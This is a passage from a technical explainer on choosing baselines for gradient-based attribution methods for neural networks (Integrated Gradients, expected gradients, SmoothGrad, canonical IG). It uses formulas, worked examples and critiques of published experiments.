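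Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, tested contrasts of this kind by pairing each image with an edited version that the classifier assigned to another class. They then copied pixels from the original into the edited version, in order of attribution, and scored how quickly the original prediction returned, with 1 as the best possible score. They used MNIST, microscope images of synapses in the fruit-fly brain, and two artificial datasets of simple shapes, Disc-A and Disc-B.

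| Dataset | IG, edited image as baseline | Pixel difference alone | IG, all-zero baseline | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In Disc-B, the network classifies images by which of three shapes is missing. IG with an all-zero baseline did no better than a random map, while the contrast scored 0.91. The synapse images also suit a contrastive question. A network can identify from them which neurotransmitter a synapse releases, but human experts cannot, so biologists want to know what distinguishes the classes. However, the test copies pixels into the same image that served as the baseline, which favours the contrast.

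On three of the four datasets, subtracting one picture from the other ranked the pixels as well as IG did (see the pixel-difference column), so the gradients added nothing that this test could detect. This is harmless when the pictures differ only in relevant ways. It is a concern when the baseline is an unrelated photograph, because the pixel difference would then contain the whole of the other scene.

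### Separating the input from the baseline

Keeping the signs of the attributions is the simplest safeguard. In the three-pixel model, an absolute-value map gives the second pixel 0.8, so the pixel appears to support the prediction. The signed value is −0.8, which prompts the user to check the baseline. The negative sign is still easy to misread as meaning that the pixel's light lowers the output. The pixel has a positive weight, so its light raises the output, and its attribution is negative only because the baseline is brighter there.

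Morasso and colleagues show the average gradient beside the attributions in their figures. Doing so resolves this case, because a linear model's gradients are its weights whatever the baseline. In a deep network, the baseline can affect the gradients too. In their artificial examples, the path from a badly placed baseline accumulated gradients from several segments of the decision boundary, which corrupted the attributions.

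A more general check is to repeat the calculation with other photographs as baselines. In a linear model, the term $w_i x_i$ stays the same in every map, and only $w_i x'_i$ changes with the baseline. If the second pixel of the baseline were 0 instead of 0.9, its attribution would go from −0.8 to 0.1. A patch that appears with only one photograph probably comes from that photograph. If the patch keeps its sign and rough size over many unrelated baselines, it probably reflects the input.

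Merrick and Taly found that Shapley values can vary widely with the choice of a single baseline. Their model predicts hourly bicycle rentals from five features, and they explained a prediction of 210 rentals by comparing it with other hours in the data, one at a time. The hour of the day had the largest Shapley value, ignoring sign, in more than 60% of these comparisons. But its values were spread widely on both sides of zero, so their mean was only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. Averaging over many baselines keeps any one of them from dominating, but here it also made the hour of the day look almost irrelevant.

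## Sampling baselines at random

If a single photograph leaves traces in the saliency map, an obvious remedy is to average over many. Gabriel Erion and colleagues turned this idea into a method, expected gradients (EG), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Instead of one baseline, the user chooses a reference distribution $D$, usually the training images. A pixel's EG attribution is its average IG attribution over baselines from that distribution:

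$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The second expression treats the integral over the path as another average, over a number $\alpha$ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It leads directly to an algorithm:

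1. Draw a baseline $x'$ from $D$ and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the intermediate image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by $x_i - x'_i$.
3. Repeat this $k$ times and average the results.

Each draw takes one gradient, so EG with 200 baselines takes about as much computation as IG with one baseline and 200 steps. A user could instead run IG in full from every baseline. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) did this in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, with 50 steps per baseline. At that setting, 200 baselines would take 10,000 gradients.

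To compare the two approaches for one pixel, let $B$ be the variance of its IG attribution between baselines, and $W$ the average variance between points on the same path. With a budget of $N$ gradients, the two estimates have the variances

$$\frac{B + W}{N} \;\;\text{(one point per path)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{mB}{N} \;\;\text{($m$ evenly spaced points per path)},$$

if $m$ points are enough to make each integral nearly exact. One point per path is better unless $W$ is more than $m - 1$ times as large as $B$. For the same number of gradients, it is therefore usually better to use more baselines than to follow each path more closely.

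EG has its own form of completeness. Averaging the IG version over all baselines gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big],$$

the output at the input minus the mean output over the baselines. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$ provides a check. Its IG attributions from the baselines 0, 0.5 and 1.5 were 1, 0.5 and 0. If the three baselines are equally likely, EG is 0.5. The output at 2 is 1 and the mean output at the baselines is 0.5, so the relation holds. Single draws do not satisfy it. From the baseline 0, a draw gives 2 if $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 if it is above.

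*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that with a distribution of reference runs, the attributions explain how a forecast differs from an expected forecast, rather than from another particular run. Likewise, for images, EG explains why an image's score differs from the average score over a collection, not why the network scores that image higher than another.

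### Linear models and the mean image

In a linear model the gradient is the weight $w_i$ everywhere, so averaging affects only the pixel difference:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[w_i (x_i - x'_i)\big] = w_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the pixel's mean over the baselines. This is the IG attribution from the mean image. The three-pixel model with weights 2, 1 and −1 shows the same thing in numbers, with the two photographs that served as its baselines earlier.

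| Baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Second photograph (0.3, 0.9, 0.1) | 1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Average of the two maps | 1.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean image (0.2, 0.9, 0.3) | 1.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

For a linear model, one run from the mean image, which is almost uniformly grey, gives the same attributions as averaging over thousands of photographs. Any advantage that EG has over the mean image must therefore come from the network's nonlinearity. The earlier two-pixel function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2)$ is a simple nonlinear case. The next table compares four reference distributions that all have a mid-grey mean image, and the input is again $(1, 0)$.

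| Reference distribution | Mean output at the baselines | Bright pixel | Dark pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey only | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Uniform noise, pixels independent | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Plain images of a random grey level | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Black or white, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Independent noise gives the same attributions as plain grey here because this function is linear in each pixel when the other is held fixed. The plain images give different attributions because their two pixels always match, which lowers the function's average output. How a baseline's pixels vary together can therefore matter as much as their individual values.

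The linear result also limits a common claim about colour. Erion and colleagues say that EG avoids forcing a particular pixel value to be unimportant. No pixel matches all the baselines, so this seems right. But positive and negative differences can cancel. If $G_i$ is the average gradient at pixel $i$ on the path from a given baseline, then

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = (x_i - \mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[G_i] - \mathrm{Cov}(x'_i, G_i).$$

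For a pixel at its mean value, the first term is zero, so the pixel can receive credit only through the covariance, when the gradient tends to differ between baselines that are dark at that pixel and baselines that are bright there. In a linear model the covariance is zero, so middle tones still receive no credit. In an image classifier the covariance is usually not zero, so colour blindness is reduced by an amount that depends on the network.

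### How many baselines are enough

If a pixel has a weight of 1 in a linear model and its value has a standard deviation of 0.25 across the training images, its attribution from one random baseline also has a standard deviation of 0.25. Averaging over $n$ independent baselines divides this by $\sqrt{n}$. For the last column of the table, we assume that the correct attribution is 0.05 and that the errors follow a normal distribution.

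| Baselines | Typical error | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 2% |
| 400 | 0.0125 | below 0.01% |

Halving the error takes four times as many baselines. Baniecki and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 100 samples give an error of 10% and 10,000 give 1%. The rule holds when the standard deviation is about as large as the quantity being estimated. For this pixel the standard deviation is five times as large, so 100 baselines give an error of 50%, and reaching 10% takes 2,500.

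The errors at different pixels are not independent, because each baseline is a whole picture. In a linear model, the error at pixel $i$ is $w_i$ times the difference between $\mu_i$ and the average of the sampled baselines at that pixel. With 100 photographs, a goldfinch in one of them contributes only 1% of the map. The remaining error is a blend of all 100 pictures, with about a tenth of the contrast of a single photograph. With noise baselines, the error is faint static.

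In a deep network, the random position on each path adds further error. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the running total of the attributions for both methods and finds that EG converges more slowly than IG with 500 samples each. It says that it seems subjective whether avoiding colour blindness justifies the slower convergence. For comparison, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found 128 steps sufficient for IG with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, relative to a 300-step reference.

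Erion and colleagues measured convergence on an artificial dataset with 60 features. They explained 1,000 examples using all 1,000 as baselines and compared the result with those from smaller samples. The attributions had largely settled at 100 to 200 baselines, and they used 200 from then on. This range does not apply directly to photographs. The formula for the error does not include the number of features, but a single pixel in an image of 50,000 usually has a small attribution, so the same absolute error is a larger fraction of it.

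The number of points needed per path also depends on the model. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) compared gradient sampling with a slower Shapley-value method on 72 baseline-input pairs from an industrial process. A few points per path were enough for a correlation above 0.99. This suggests a small $W$, as expected for a smooth, nearly linear model. The comparison gives no information about $B$, because the baseline in each pair was fixed.

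Baniecki and colleagues measured the sampling error of EG on image datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They used small three-layer networks and repeated each experiment 33 times with new samples. Sets chosen to resemble the whole dataset reached the same error as random samples with a half to a third as many images. They also warn that sampling error can change which features rank highest.

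A different random seed can therefore give a different explanation of the same prediction. Baniecki and colleagues mention the risk that a researcher tries several seeds and keeps the result that looks best. According to a description they quote, some methods in SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, reduce any larger dataset to 100 random examples. A user may not notice this sampling.

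The sample's class mix also varies. With 1,000 equally common classes, 100 random baselines have a 90% chance of containing no image from the input's own class. With two equally common classes, each class's share of the 100 baselines typically varies by about five percentage points. For a confident classifier, this shifts the mean output at the baselines, and therefore the total attribution divided among the pixels, by about 0.05 from seed to seed.

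Completeness is a weaker check on convergence for EG than for IG. If the user compares the total attribution with the mean output of the same sampled baselines, a linear model passes with a single baseline, even though its individual attributions may be far off. A better check is to estimate the error of each pixel's attribution by dividing the standard deviation of its $k$ contributions by $\sqrt{k}$, which requires only keeping a running sum of squares. A pixel whose attribution is smaller in magnitude than twice this error could easily have the opposite sign.

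### Noise or training images

EG works with any reference distribution, so the user still has to choose one. The Distill article asks whether this has "simply postponed the problem" of choosing a baseline. Averaging over many draws of either uniform noise or training images fills the gaps that a single draw leaves, but the two distributions define absence differently.

Averaging over noise images removes the chance effects of a particular draw, but not the network's response to noise in general. A classifier probably responds to all noise images in much the same way, so if it gives one of them a high score for "jellyfish", it may well do the same for the rest. The mean output at the baselines would then be high for that class, however many images were drawn. Photographs differ in content, so their scores are spread over the network's classes.

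The Distill article argues for using training images as baselines by assuming, as supervised learning does, that training and test data come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, training images are the natural model of what an unknown pixel might have been. Each one also preserves the dependence between neighbouring pixels. But EG draws the whole baseline without regard to the input, so its paths still pass through images that overlay two unrelated pictures. Erion and colleagues present averaging over a dataset as a way to model not knowing a feature's value, but it models knowing nothing about the picture, including the pixels next to the one in question.

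### The relation to SmoothGrad

The third option in the Distill article is Gaussian noise centred on the input, which connects EG to an older method. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that a pixel's gradient can change sharply when noise too weak for a person to see is added to the image. They therefore averaged the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

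They recommended a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's intensity range and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye, on a set of images that included 200 random ones, and found them more coherent than those of plain gradients or IG.

To derive the connection, write the baseline as $x' = x + \varepsilon$. Then $x - x' = -\varepsilon$, the intermediate image is $x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon$, and

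$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\, \frac{\partial F\big(x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

The Distill article compares this with a variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy pixel value $x_i + \varepsilon_i$. It calls the two methods quite similar, with two differences: the factor in front of the gradient, and the fact that SmoothGrad always uses $\alpha = 0$. (Its formula for EG has $\varepsilon_i$ where the derivation gives $-\varepsilon_i$.)

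The factor in front matters more than this suggests. For Gaussian noise and a smooth function $g$, a standard identity known as Stein's lemma states that $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i\, g(\varepsilon)] = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\partial g / \partial \varepsilon_i]$. Applied to the two methods, it gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = -\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[(1 - \alpha)\, \frac{\partial^2 F\big(x + (1 - \alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i^2}\right],$$

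$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\, \frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = x_i\, \mathrm{SG}_i(x) + \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2 F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i^2}\right].$$

EG with this baseline measures the function's curvature near the input, while SmoothGrad measures its average slope. The mean of the baselines is the input, so in a linear model every EG attribution is zero, whereas SmoothGrad returns the weights. The two formulas share only the curvature term, which has opposite signs in them.

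A finite sample can hide this. With 500 draws in a linear model, the error at each pixel is typically about $0.045\,\sigma |w_i|$. A map of absolute values, scaled to its own maximum, would therefore reflect the size of the weights and look like a noisy gradient map, even though the correct attributions are all zero.

The Distill article clips the noisy baseline to the valid range, so the baseline of a black pixel can't be darker than the pixel and is on average about $0.4\sigma$ brighter. The pixel's slope therefore contributes to its attribution again, and the same holds for white pixels, whose baselines can't be brighter. For middle tones, the slope still contributes almost nothing unless the noise is strong enough to reach both ends of the range. SmoothGrad does not clip, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise in SmoothGrad's maps to samples outside the valid range, a share it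 puts at up to 12.6%.

The Distill article suggests that SmoothGrad's maps are smooth because independent noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer rely on one pixel out of a group. Smilkov and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that averaging removes meaningless local fluctuations of the gradient. Both are conjectures, but the simpler one does not depend on the two methods being alike.

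GradientSHAP, a widely used relative of EG, samples points between a baseline and the input. According to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), it also adds Gaussian noise to the input, but *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* uses the same name for a version without this noise. If a program uses the noisy copy throughout, the attributions add up to the average output over noisy copies minus the mean output at the baselines. That average is not quite the model's output for the original input.

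### Comparing an image with the whole dataset

When the baselines are training images, the mean output for a class in the completeness relation is close to that class's frequency in the training data, provided the network has fitted those data well and its last layer has an adjustable constant for each class. In the earlier example, class 1 makes up 70% of the images and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.95, so EG distributes about 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. A single baseline that met the class-frequency standard of neutrality would give the same total, but with EG no individual baseline has to meet it.

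The average mixes two kinds of comparison. Seven in ten baselines belong to class 1, so their scores differ little from the image's and their attributions mostly cancel. The other three account for most of the total. The class 1 baselines add mainly noise if the user wants to know what separates class 1 from the rest, but they belong in the average if the user wants to know why this image scored higher than a typical one.

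For ImageNet, nearly all baselines come from classes other than the input's. About 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, however, so roughly one baseline in eight shows a dog. EG therefore compares a Doberman with other dogs far more often than it compares a killer whale with other whales, and evidence that all dogs share, such as fur, may get somewhat less credit. Sampling baselines from a different training set would change the map even if the network stayed the same.

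EG also shows only how an image differs from others in the collection. If inputs and baselines come from the same distribution, each pixel's signed attributions average to zero over all inputs, because swapping input and baseline reverses every sign. To find the pixels that matter across a dataset, Erion and colleagues average the absolute values instead.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish a reference point from a reference distribution and argue that a saliency map means little unless researchers report such choices with it. For EG, that means reporting the dataset, the number of draws, the seed and whether they balanced the classes.

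### The original experiments

Erion and colleagues developed EG mainly for training networks. They added a penalty to the training objective that discourages unwanted attributions, such as large differences between neighbouring pixels. Computing this penalty with IG would take tens to hundreds of extra gradients at every training step. EG needed only one baseline per image, because training averages over many steps. They took the baselines from the current batch, shifting it by one place so that each image was compared with another.

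On CIFAR-10, the penalty produced smoother maps and made the network more robust to noise. At high noise levels, its accuracy was more than twice that of an ordinary network, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. A weaker penalty lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point, but the gain in robustness was modest, and penalising plain gradients did about as well. These results support using EG as a training signal that takes little compute, but they don't show that its maps are more accurate, since penalising a rough estimate can still improve a network.

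The evidence on accuracy comes from synthetic tabular data with 60 features. Erion and colleagues trained a model on 900 examples and explained its predictions on 100 others. They then removed or kept features in the order each method ranked them, in 18 variants of the test. The table shows four of these variants for a dataset in which some groups of three features were near-copies (higher is better).

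| Test | EG | IG | Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep features that raise the output, fill the rest with the mean | 3.731 | 3.667 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Remove features that raise the output, fill with the mean | 3.612 | 3.539 | 0.035 | −0.053 |
| Keep features with large absolute attributions, impute the rest | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.715 |
| Remove features with large absolute attributions, impute them | 0.880 | 0.822 | 0.616 | 0.275 |

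EG scored higher than IG in 17 of the 18 variants, which Erion and colleagues report as highly significant ($p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$). That calculation treats the variants as independent, although they all use the same data and model. EG's lead was typically about 2%, much smaller than the gap between either method and plain gradients.

We should expect a small margin here. The features have a mean of zero and the label is a linear function of them, so a network that learns this function well is nearly linear. For a linear model, EG is the same as IG from the mean, which here is an all-zero baseline. Averaging over baselines can therefore help little on this benchmark, and the result provides almost no evidence about photographs, where nonlinearity is strong. For ImageNet, Erion and colleagues show maps from Inception V4 with 200 samples for each method. EG highlights black parts of objects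 that IG with a black baseline leaves out, but this is a visual comparison of a few pictures.

### Sampling baselines along one path

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) proposes an average that takes less computation. The method starts with one ordinary baseline $x'$ and draws further baselines only from the straight path between $x'$ and the input $x$. Each sampled baseline is $b_s = x' + s(x - x')$, where $s$ is a random number between 0 and 1 with probability density $p$. The attribution is the average of $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b_s)$ over $s$.

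This average needs no sampling. The path from $b_s$ to the input is the last part of the original path, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, b_s) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_s^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The gradient at position $\alpha$ enters this integral whenever $s$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Its weight in the average is therefore the probability of that event, $G(\alpha)$, and path-sampled IG becomes

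$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 G(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

If $s$ is uniformly distributed on $[0, 1]$, then $G(\alpha) = \alpha$. The method is then ordinary IG with weights that rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and it takes the same amount of compute.

The formula keeps the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black starting baseline, black pixels still get exactly zero attribution. The choice of $x'$ matters as much as before, even though Kamalov and colleagues offer the method as a response to IG's dependence on the baseline.

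The attributions sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output along the path, so their total is small if the output rises early. Miglani and colleagues found that Inception-v3's output completed 90% of its rise within the first 28% of the path. If the output rose steadily within each of the two parts, the attributions from path-sampled IG with uniform sampling would sum to only about 19% of the total from IG.

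Kamalov and colleagues claim that the method reduces noise. They model the gradient along the path as a smooth signal plus independent random noise at every point. The variance of the attribution is then proportional to the average squared weight, which is 1 for IG and

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{3}$$

for uniform path sampling. To test this, they took a linear, a quadratic and a sigmoid function of three variables, added artificial noise to the gradients and ran 1,000 trials for each. The variance ratios were 0.336, 0.334 and 0.339. But the noise was the same for all three functions, so the ratio had to be about one third in each case. The test confirms the integral and says nothing about the gradients of a real network.

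Lower variance is also no gain if the signal shrinks with it. When the gradient's signal is constant along the path, as for the linear function, the weights cut the attribution itself to one half. The squared signal divided by the variance is then

$$\frac{(1/2)^2}{1/3} = \frac{3}{4}$$

of its value for IG, so the noise becomes larger relative to the signal. Simply halving every IG attribution would reduce the variance to one quarter, and the saliency map would look exactly the same. The outcome depends on where on the path the signal lies. The table assumes an IG attribution of 1 in each case.

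| Signal along the path | Path-sampled attribution | Squared signal ÷ variance, compared with IG |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Growing in proportion to $\alpha$ | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Constant over the first 28%, then zero | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Path sampling helps when the signal grows towards the input but does badly when the signal appears early in the path. Kamalov and colleagues expect path sampling to filter out noise that accumulates near the baseline, whereas Miglani and colleagues found that attributions from late in the path were noisier and proposed keeping the early ones.

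The claim about speed is correct, but only for baselines that lie on one line, because a single integral then covers them all. With $m$ evenly spaced points on a smooth path, the error falls in proportion to $1/m$, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for random draws, and the results on the sigmoid function were consistent with this. Training images do not lie on a line, so EG over a dataset keeps the slower rate as long as the draws are independent.

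## Selecting and weighting the sampled images

Expected gradients (EG) gives every image in the reference distribution the same weight. A user can instead give baseline $x^{(j)}$ its own weight $\lambda_j$, with the weights adding up to 1:

$$A_i(x) = \sum_j \lambda_j\, \mathrm{IG}_i\big(x, x^{(j)}\big), \qquad \sum_i A_i(x) = F(x) - \sum_j \lambda_j\, F\big(x^{(j)}\big).$$

The weights determine both the reference output and each pixel's attribution. A weight of zero leaves an image out, so selecting baselines is a special case of weighting them. Published methods differ in which images they weight most heavily, and some make opposite choices.

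### The mean input does not give the mean prediction

In a working paper, Hentschel proposes canonical Integrated Gradients (canonical IG) to explain why a model gives a particular output rather than the one it would give with no information about the case. This neutral prediction is the mean outcome for regression and the list of class frequencies for classification.

The mean input looks like the natural baseline for this question, but in a nonlinear model its output usually differs from the mean output. Hentschel illustrates the gap with

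$$F(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2,$$

where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean input $(0, 0)$ has an output of 1. The mean output is 2, because the variance of $x_1$ adds 1 to the average of the squared term. IG from the mean input therefore explains a difference from 1 when the user asked about a difference from 2.

The gap also appears in a network that Hentschel trained to predict the logarithm of house prices. The mean of the training data was 12.014, or about \$165,000, but the network predicted 11.948, or about \$154,500, for a house with average features.

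Many inputs have the neutral output. In the example they form a parabola, $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2 = 2$. Canonical IG averages IG over the data that lie on this curve:

$$A_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, X') \,\big|\, F(X') = F_0\big],$$

where $X'$ is a random input from the data and $F_0$ is the neutral prediction. The next table applies this to the input $(3, 0)$, whose output is 4. For this function, a feature's attribution is simply its term at the input minus the average of that term over the baselines.

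| Reference | Mean output at the baselines | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| EG | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Canonical IG | 2 | 2.44 | −0.44 | 2 |

EG and canonical IG explain the same total but divide it differently between the features. The value of $x_2$ is exactly average, so EG assigns it zero. Canonical IG assigns it −0.44 because $x_2$ averages 0.44 among the neutral inputs. The two features are independent in the data, but selecting inputs by their output links them, since an input with a moderate $x_1$ needs a positive $x_2$ for the output to reach 2. Hentschel regards the −0.44 as real information about how the model departs from neutrality. A user who expects an average feature value to receive no credit may disagree.

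Canonical IG converges faster than EG as baselines are added. With one random baseline, the variance of the attributions, summed over both features, is 7 for EG and 1.83 for canonical IG, so EG needs 3.83 times as many baselines for the same error. Nearly all of the reduction is in the attribution to $x_1$, whose variance falls from 6 to about 0.92, while the variance for $x_2$ falls only from 1 to 0.92.

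Hentschel also calls EG biased because it converges to different attributions than canonical IG. But this assumes canonical IG is correct. Someone who wanted to compare the input with the whole dataset could call canonical IG biased by the same amount.

### Kernel weights and exact neutrality

Hardly any real input has exactly the neutral output, so Hentschel gives more weight to inputs that come close. If $r_j$ is the gap between the output at baseline $j$ and the neutral output, the preliminary weight is

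$$q_j = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|r_j\|^2/\tau^2\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|r_k\|^2/\tau^2\big)}.$$

The bandwidth $\tau$ sets how quickly the weights fall off. Hentschel suggests a low percentile of the gap sizes, such as the fifth.

The weighted mean output will still miss the target slightly. A correction then finds the weights closest to $q_j$ (by a chi-square distance) that make the mean gap exactly zero. With a single output, it is

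$$\lambda_j = q_j\left(1 - \frac{\bar r\,(r_j - \bar r)}{s^2}\right),$$

where $\bar r$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the gaps under the preliminary weights. Suppose four images have gaps of −1, 0, 1 and 1, and $\tau = 1$.

| Gap | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary weight | 0.215 | 0.355 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Corrected weight | 0.309 | 0.382 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0 |

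The correction moves weight to the side that has too little. If the formula makes a weight negative, the user has to solve the problem again without allowing negative weights. No solution exists if, for example, every image has an output above the neutral output. Hentschel treats the lack of a solution as a sign of poor calibration or a shift in the data.

For a classifier, the gap is a list of logit differences. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the method first subtracts the mean logit. With class frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%, the neutral logits are then 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88.

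Averaging logits can give a reference probability that differs from the class frequencies. Suppose a two-class network is confident about every image. The logit of class 1 exceeds that of class 2 by 6 for 70% of the images and is 6 below it for the rest. The average difference is 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.92 for class 1, although only 70% of the images belong to it. EG applied to logits would explain the prediction relative to this 0.92. Canonical IG reaches the correct 0.70 by giving the class 1 images 57% of the weight and the class 2 images 43%. Its reference is neutral only because confident predictions for the two classes offset each other, since no image in this dataset is close to neutral.

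*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) applies the same idea to Shapley values but uses the mean logits as the neutral target, which is 0.92 in the two-class example. The two papers' definitions of neutrality roughly agree when the classes are equally common and the network is equally confident about each.

### The digit study

Hentschel tested canonical IG on a collection of 1,797 handwritten digits, each an image of 8 by 8 pixels. A small network trained on 1,257 of them classified 98.1% of the other 540 correctly. Hentschel then dropped the images with little weight and repeated the correction, and found that 23 training images were enough for an exactly neutral reference. With these 23 images, canonical IG needs about 2% of the computation that EG needs with the full training set, although EG rarely uses a full training set in practice.

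The table compares three other references with canonical IG. The correlation uses each of the 64 pixels' average importance over all test images. The last two columns compare the maps image by image.

| Reference | Correlation with canonical IG | Shared pixels among the top five | Same top pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.75 | 2 or 3 | not given |
| Mean image | 0.990 | about 4 | 59% of images |
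| EG | 0.989 | about 4 | 55% of images |

On average, the mean image, EG and canonical IG give nearly the same attributions, but for a single digit they often rank different pixels as most important. The correct attributions are unknown, so the comparison can't show which method is right. The increase in variance was much smaller than in the regression example. For the median image, EG's variance was only 1.08 times that of canonical IG.

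The Shapley paper measured how far several references lay from its own neutral target on the same digits. In standardised units, the distance was 2.13 for a black image, 0.83 for the mean image and 0.27 for 100 random training images. A set of 100 images chosen to be neutral came to 0.16. (Standard Shapley software accepts only equally weighted images, which rules out the exact correction.)

Hentschel also drew the random set 1,000 times. The explanations typically differed by about 10% of their size and shared 92% of the ten highest-ranked pixels. The chosen set is always the same for a given network and training set, so its explanations are reproducible, as are those that use a black image.

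### Would it work with 1,000 classes?

The digit study has ten classes, the most in either paper, and its weighting already seems less selective. The effective number of baselines, $1/\sum_j \lambda_j^2$, is the number of equally weighted images that would be as spread out. It was 8.8% of the sample in the regression example and 8.4% for the house prices. A fifth-percentile bandwidth gives about 8.9% when outputs are spread evenly around the neutral value, so these references were as local as intended. For the digits, it was 27% before the small weights were dropped. If the bandwidth followed the same rule, the nearest images were not much closer to neutral than typical ones.

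This is likely to get worse with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If they are equally common, the neutral prediction gives each a probability of 0.001. A photograph with a probability of 0.9 for one class and the rest spread evenly over the others is 9.1 away from neutral in logits. If all photographs were like this one, they would be equally far from neutral and get equal weights, and canonical IG would be the same as EG.

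Weighting by distance also doesn't reliably favour uncertain predictions. A photograph that leaves the network undecided between two dog breeds, with a probability of 0.45 for each and the rest spread evenly, is 11.9 away from neutral, so it would get less weight than the confidently classified one. A photograph near neutral would have to resemble all 1,000 classes about equally. Such photographs are probably rare and unusual, which weakens the claim that real images make a realistic reference.

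More images would not help much. According to Hentschel, the best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(c+3)}$ for $n$ images and $c$ classes. Halving the bandwidth therefore takes $2^{c+3}$ times as many images, which is 8,192 times as many for ten classes and about $10^{302}$ times as many for 1,000 classes.

Exact neutrality is still possible, because confident predictions for different classes can offset each other. But the weights must satisfy 999 equations and also add up to 1, so a solution typically needs at least 1,000 images. The digit example needed at least ten and used 23. The original EG experiments on ImageNet used 200 baselines per image, so exact neutrality would take more computation than EG instead of less. One could draw a smaller random sample from the full set of weights, and Hentschel describes a correction that keeps the total exact for every sample. With nearly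 equal weights, though, the result would still be close to EG.

Hentschel acknowledges that a very large number of classes may require regularisation or fewer dimensions. A simple way to reduce the dimensions is to require neutrality only for the class being explained, which leaves one equation. Each class would then have its own set of baselines, and attributions for different classes would no longer be consistent with each other. For example, a pixel's attributions to the centred logits of all classes should sum to zero, which holds only if the classes share one set of baselines.

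### Baselines that the network treats like the input

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, choose baselines close to the input's own output, wherever that lies. They motivate this with a function that follows two different rules:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both are at most 1}, \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both are above 1}, \end{cases}$$

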